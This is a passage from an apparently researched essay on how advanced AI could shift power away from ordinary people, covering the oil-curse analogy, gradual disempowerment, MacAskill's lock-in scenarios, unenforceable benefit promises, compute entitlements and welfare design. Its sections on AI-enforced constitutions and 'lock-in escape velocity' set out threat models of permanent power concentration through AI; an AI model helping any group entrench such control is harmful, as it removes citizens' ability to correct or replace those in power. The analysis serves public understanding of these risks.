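Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided this. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. If AI works like oil, the institutions a country has before takeoff could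 matter more than any it tries to build afterwards.

The comparison with oil could understate or overstate the risk from AI. Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil and still needs its citizens to work, so it doesn't show what happens to a democracy that no longer needs them. Even autocratic oil states need human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could eventually replace those soldiers and officials, and it won't run out as oil does. But oil is found only in particular places, whereas many people could own or use AI if governments and companies let them.

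### Could people lose influence while getting richer?

People might not notice their loss of influence if their incomes were rising. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Household spending now makes up around 70% of the US economy. If it doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, because AI systems and the companies that run them bought most of the output, its share would fall to around 7%. A UBI could keep everyone comfortable, but companies would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

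In a worse case, people struggle to afford necessities in a very rich economy. AI systems need land and energy, and if their owners can outbid households for them, housing and food prices could rise beyond what a fixed benefit covers. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment.

People could lose influence without any AI system trying to take power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and the winner can spend some of its profits on lobbying and advertising to make further automation acceptable. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire instead of using AI. Each change makes the next one easier, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time to stop the process.

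*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts like its own assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. The data centre restrictions of 2026 are a reason to doubt that assumption. People who see their influence shrinking might use what remains to slow AI down, especially if they haven't yet received a comfortable benefit.

People might also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human. Dorrell reports the economist Daniel Susskind's view that we may want human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel morally obliged to keep people involved in medicine and politics. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. Their claim is too strong for a democracy where parents vote, but it could well be true of a government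 that doesn't depend on voters.

### Why the loss could be permanent

Most political arrangements eventually change, usually because rulers die, their successors want different things, or new technologies or foreign rivals upset their plans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. A ruler with advanced AI might live indefinitely, foresee most threats and have no serious rivals, so later generations might be unable to fix a bad settlement made after takeoff.

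MacAskill's clearest example is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant government could give an AI system the goal of upholding the constitution and build every police and military robot to obey it. It could store copies of the original system in several places and use them to check that later versions hadn't drifted. A constitutional right to a basic income, or a rule excluding people from it, could then last as long as the civilisation did. The arrangement would work only if researchers had learned to control such systems reliably.

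A government's power might become permanent well before it could build anything like this. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that this chance halves in each later one. It then has about an 81% chance of keeping power forever. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, its chance of surviving ten periods, each twice as long as the last and together about 10,000 years, is 35%.

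Welfare and ownership rules during the transition could affect who holds power afterwards. MacAskill considers an auction of other star systems, in which the richest bidders might gain resources that nobody could later take from them. A few AI company owners would win if they held most of the wealth, whereas more people could bid if everyone owned capital. This is very speculative, but something similar could happen on Earth if governments sold land or energy rights during a boom.

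MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future might be. His argument is more convincing about why a concentration of power could last than about whether ordinary welfare policy would prevent one.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

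Suppose a government persuades workers to accept rapid automation by promising them a generous income for life. The workers give up their jobs now, but they depend on the government to keep paying after they have lost the power to punish it for stopping. This is a commitment problem, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have used to explain why elites sometimes give people the vote instead of promising to treat them better. A promise can lapse once the threat that produced it has gone, but people who can vote may be able to renew the promise.

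The strike table shows when a government would break its promise to pay the benefit. Suppose the benefit costs 20% of output, and half of all workers would strike for as long as the government refused to pay. If labour's share of output were 60%, stopping the benefit would save 20% of output, but the strike would reduce output by 34%, so even a selfish government would keep paying. If labour's share were 20%, the strike would reduce output by only 13%, and a selfish government would stop paying. The strikers would also find it hard to hold out if the benefit had been most of their income.

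A legal right can fail in this way. Parliament cut back the right to poor relief in England in 1834, when few of the labourers who relied on it could vote.

Competition between countries could also pressure a government to break a promise it wants to keep. Suppose growth is proportional to investment, and a country that invests 80% of its output grows by 30% a year. A rival that pays for benefits by cutting investment to 60% grows by 22.5%. If the two economies start at the same size, the first is 1.8 times as large as the second after ten years. A government that feared its rival's army might then cut benefits even if it cared about the recipients. An agreement between the two countries on how fast to build would reduce this pressure.

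### Which arrangements would be hardest to undo?

Arrangements that pay a person the same amount today can differ greatly in how easily a government could take the money away.

| Arrangement | How a government could undo it | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual benefits | Cut the budget, or let inflation shrink the payments | Vote or protest |
| Constitutional right to an income | Amend the constitution, replace the judges or ignore their rulings | Go to court as well |
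| Individually owned capital | Tax it heavily or confiscate it | Sell it, go to court or vote as shareholders |
| Compute entitlement | Override it, or build chips that it doesn't cover | Withhold the compute |

Annual benefits are the easiest to cut, but how easily depends on their design. The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation*, by Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that protection should be automatic rather than depend on decisions made during a crisis. For example, payments could rise whenever more people lose work. Opponents would then have to pass a law to stop them, whereas a benefit that needs yearly renewal ends if politicians do nothing.

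A constitutional right to an income is harder to repeal than an ordinary law, but if it guarantees a fixed dollar amount, it could fall far behind average income. A right to $20,000 a year would be a quarter of an average income of $80,000. If average income grew twentyfold, it would be just over 1%. A right to a fixed share of national income would keep pace with average income, though the government would still have to raise the money from companies that can move their profits abroad.

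Individually owned capital doesn't need a new payment from the government each year. Norway's fund, by contrast, belongs to the state, so a Norwegian who disagrees with its managers can't withdraw her $300,000 portion. But individual owners who can sell their shares may do so when they need cash, and a few buyers could end up owning most of the shares. Banning sales would prevent this but give owners less control over their property.

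*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes compute entitlements because a government that distributes wealth could later withhold it. Each citizen would get a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, and only that citizen could activate that portion or lease it to others. People could then withhold compute as workers now withhold labour. Of the four arrangements, this comes closest to replacing the leverage people would lose with their jobs.

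Giving citizens keys to compute, which they could choose to lease out, would give the public some direct control over the pace of AI. Suppose citizens' keys cover half of a country's compute and a fifth of the holders refuse to lease theirs. The country would lose 10% of its compute, which would delay AI by about four weeks if compute were growing fourfold a year. If every holder refused, the delay would be six months.

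The keys would have to cover new chips as well as existing ones. If they covered half of today's compute but nothing built later, and total compute grew fourfold each year, their share would fall to 0.8% in three years. Someone would also have to build the locks, and a government or company that controlled the data centres might find a way around them. Many people would probably lease out their keys for long periods in return for a steady income, and the company that held the leases could ignore those people until the leases ended.

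### Would a different economic system be safer?

Researchers who oppose the pursuit of economic growth in rich countries think the problem starts earlier. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is more dangerous if people develop it in an economy that aims at endless growth, because companies there compete on profit and speed, which gives them a reason to neglect safety. They want society to aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits, and they prefer AI tools that help people over AI agents that act on their own.

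Their argument about competition fits the models of racing laboratories discussed earlier. They also warn, less convincingly, that building AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue growth as its own goal, even at humanity's expense. Developers train models on text and particular tasks, and an AI system doesn't necessarily adopt the goals of the economy around it. A country that had given up on growth could still build dangerous AI for its army.

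Some of their proposals would affect AI directly. Limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets", could slow development whatever happened to the rest of the economy. They also suggest turning the leading laboratories into non-profits under collective ownership, or creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. A single public laboratory might end the race between companies, but Drago and Laine warn that centralising AI is the most likely way to cause the intelligence curse, because whoever ran the laboratory would depend on nobody else.

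O'Neill and colleagues also argue that redistributing income isn't enough, because differences in wealth would remain, and so would the differences in power that result. They would use the gains from AI to pay for a job guarantee, partly because people might lose their sense of purpose on a basic income. Guaranteed jobs in care or education could give people some bargaining power if others relied on the work. But if AI could do the work more cheaply, the government could cancel the jobs almost as easily as it could cancel a benefit.

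Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful. They think institutional reforms alone "won't be stable", so they want developers to build AI that extends what individuals can do and that its users control. This could preserve people's leverage as long as a person working with AI outperforms AI working alone. Once AI alone does just as well, people would again need laws or property to protect them.

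### Votes, courts and the people who defend benefits

Retired people are the clearest evidence that influence doesn't depend only on work. They can't strike, but politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Younger workers also have reason to support pensions, since they expect to retire and often have retired parents. A UBI would have even more defenders because every voter would receive it. Shopkeepers and landlords who relied on recipients' spending would also have reason to defend it.

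Narrow programmes have fewer defenders. Relatively few people had a stake in Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, and it lapsed in 2022. A benefit only for people who lost their jobs to AI might be similarly fragile while those people were a small minority. If so, a modest payment to everyone could last longer than a generous one to a few, even if it did less for the clerks who lost their jobs first.

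These defenders help only while elections still decide who governs. The director of an AI governance research group told Dorrell that governments may accept dramatic economic change, and that the question then is whether they respond to the public or to other interests. If AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, they could threaten to leave whenever voters asked for too much. Companies could also use AI to influence what voters believe. Elections might continue for decades but have less and less effect.

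Benefits paid before takeoff might therefore matter mainly because they help preserve democracy. Mass unemployment can damage democracy long before human labour becomes unnecessary. German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and Dorrell notes that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis. The Ideas Letter draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who blamed the collapse of interwar democracy partly on governments that failed to protect people from economic shocks. It credits the welfare states built after 1945 with restoring stability.

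The historical evidence is suggestive but not decisive. The United States also had mass unemployment in the 1930s and remained a democracy. Post-war governments still needed workers, which may be why their welfare states lasted. Still, if established democracies do cope better with oil wealth, a benefit system that helped a democracy survive the first wave of job losses could have lasting value, even if a later government replaced all its programmes.

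### What if the early rules are wrong?

Making arrangements hard to undo also makes mistakes hard to correct. MacAskill cites the US Constitution as one example of how values can persist, since its liberal principles have survived for more than two centuries. But it also originally protected slavery, which took a civil war to end.

People designing an AI settlement today could easily leave someone out. Capital accounts given only to current adults would exclude their children, and a national dividend would exclude foreigners who lost their jobs to the same AI systems. Drago and Laine fear something like a global caste system, in which people's prospects depend on their country of birth. MacAskill worries that if people can choose the values of the AI systems and children that come after them, they might make the moral views of their own time permanent.

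The designers would also have to guess what the future economy would look like. Strong rights to keep a particular job would be valuable if AI continued to assist workers, but could become an obstacle if it made most jobs unnecessary. A permanent token tax might raise very little once software became cheap.

One way to reduce these risks is to make the basic entitlement hard to remove and the details easier to change. A constitution could guarantee every resident, including those not yet born, a minimum share of national income, and let each legislature decide which taxes paid for it and how to divide it between cash and capital. A government could still abuse that discretion, for example by paying the minimum in shares that nobody was allowed to sell. Requiring a referendum for any change that reduced people's control over their share would make such abuse harder, if voters could still remove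 a government that ignored the result.
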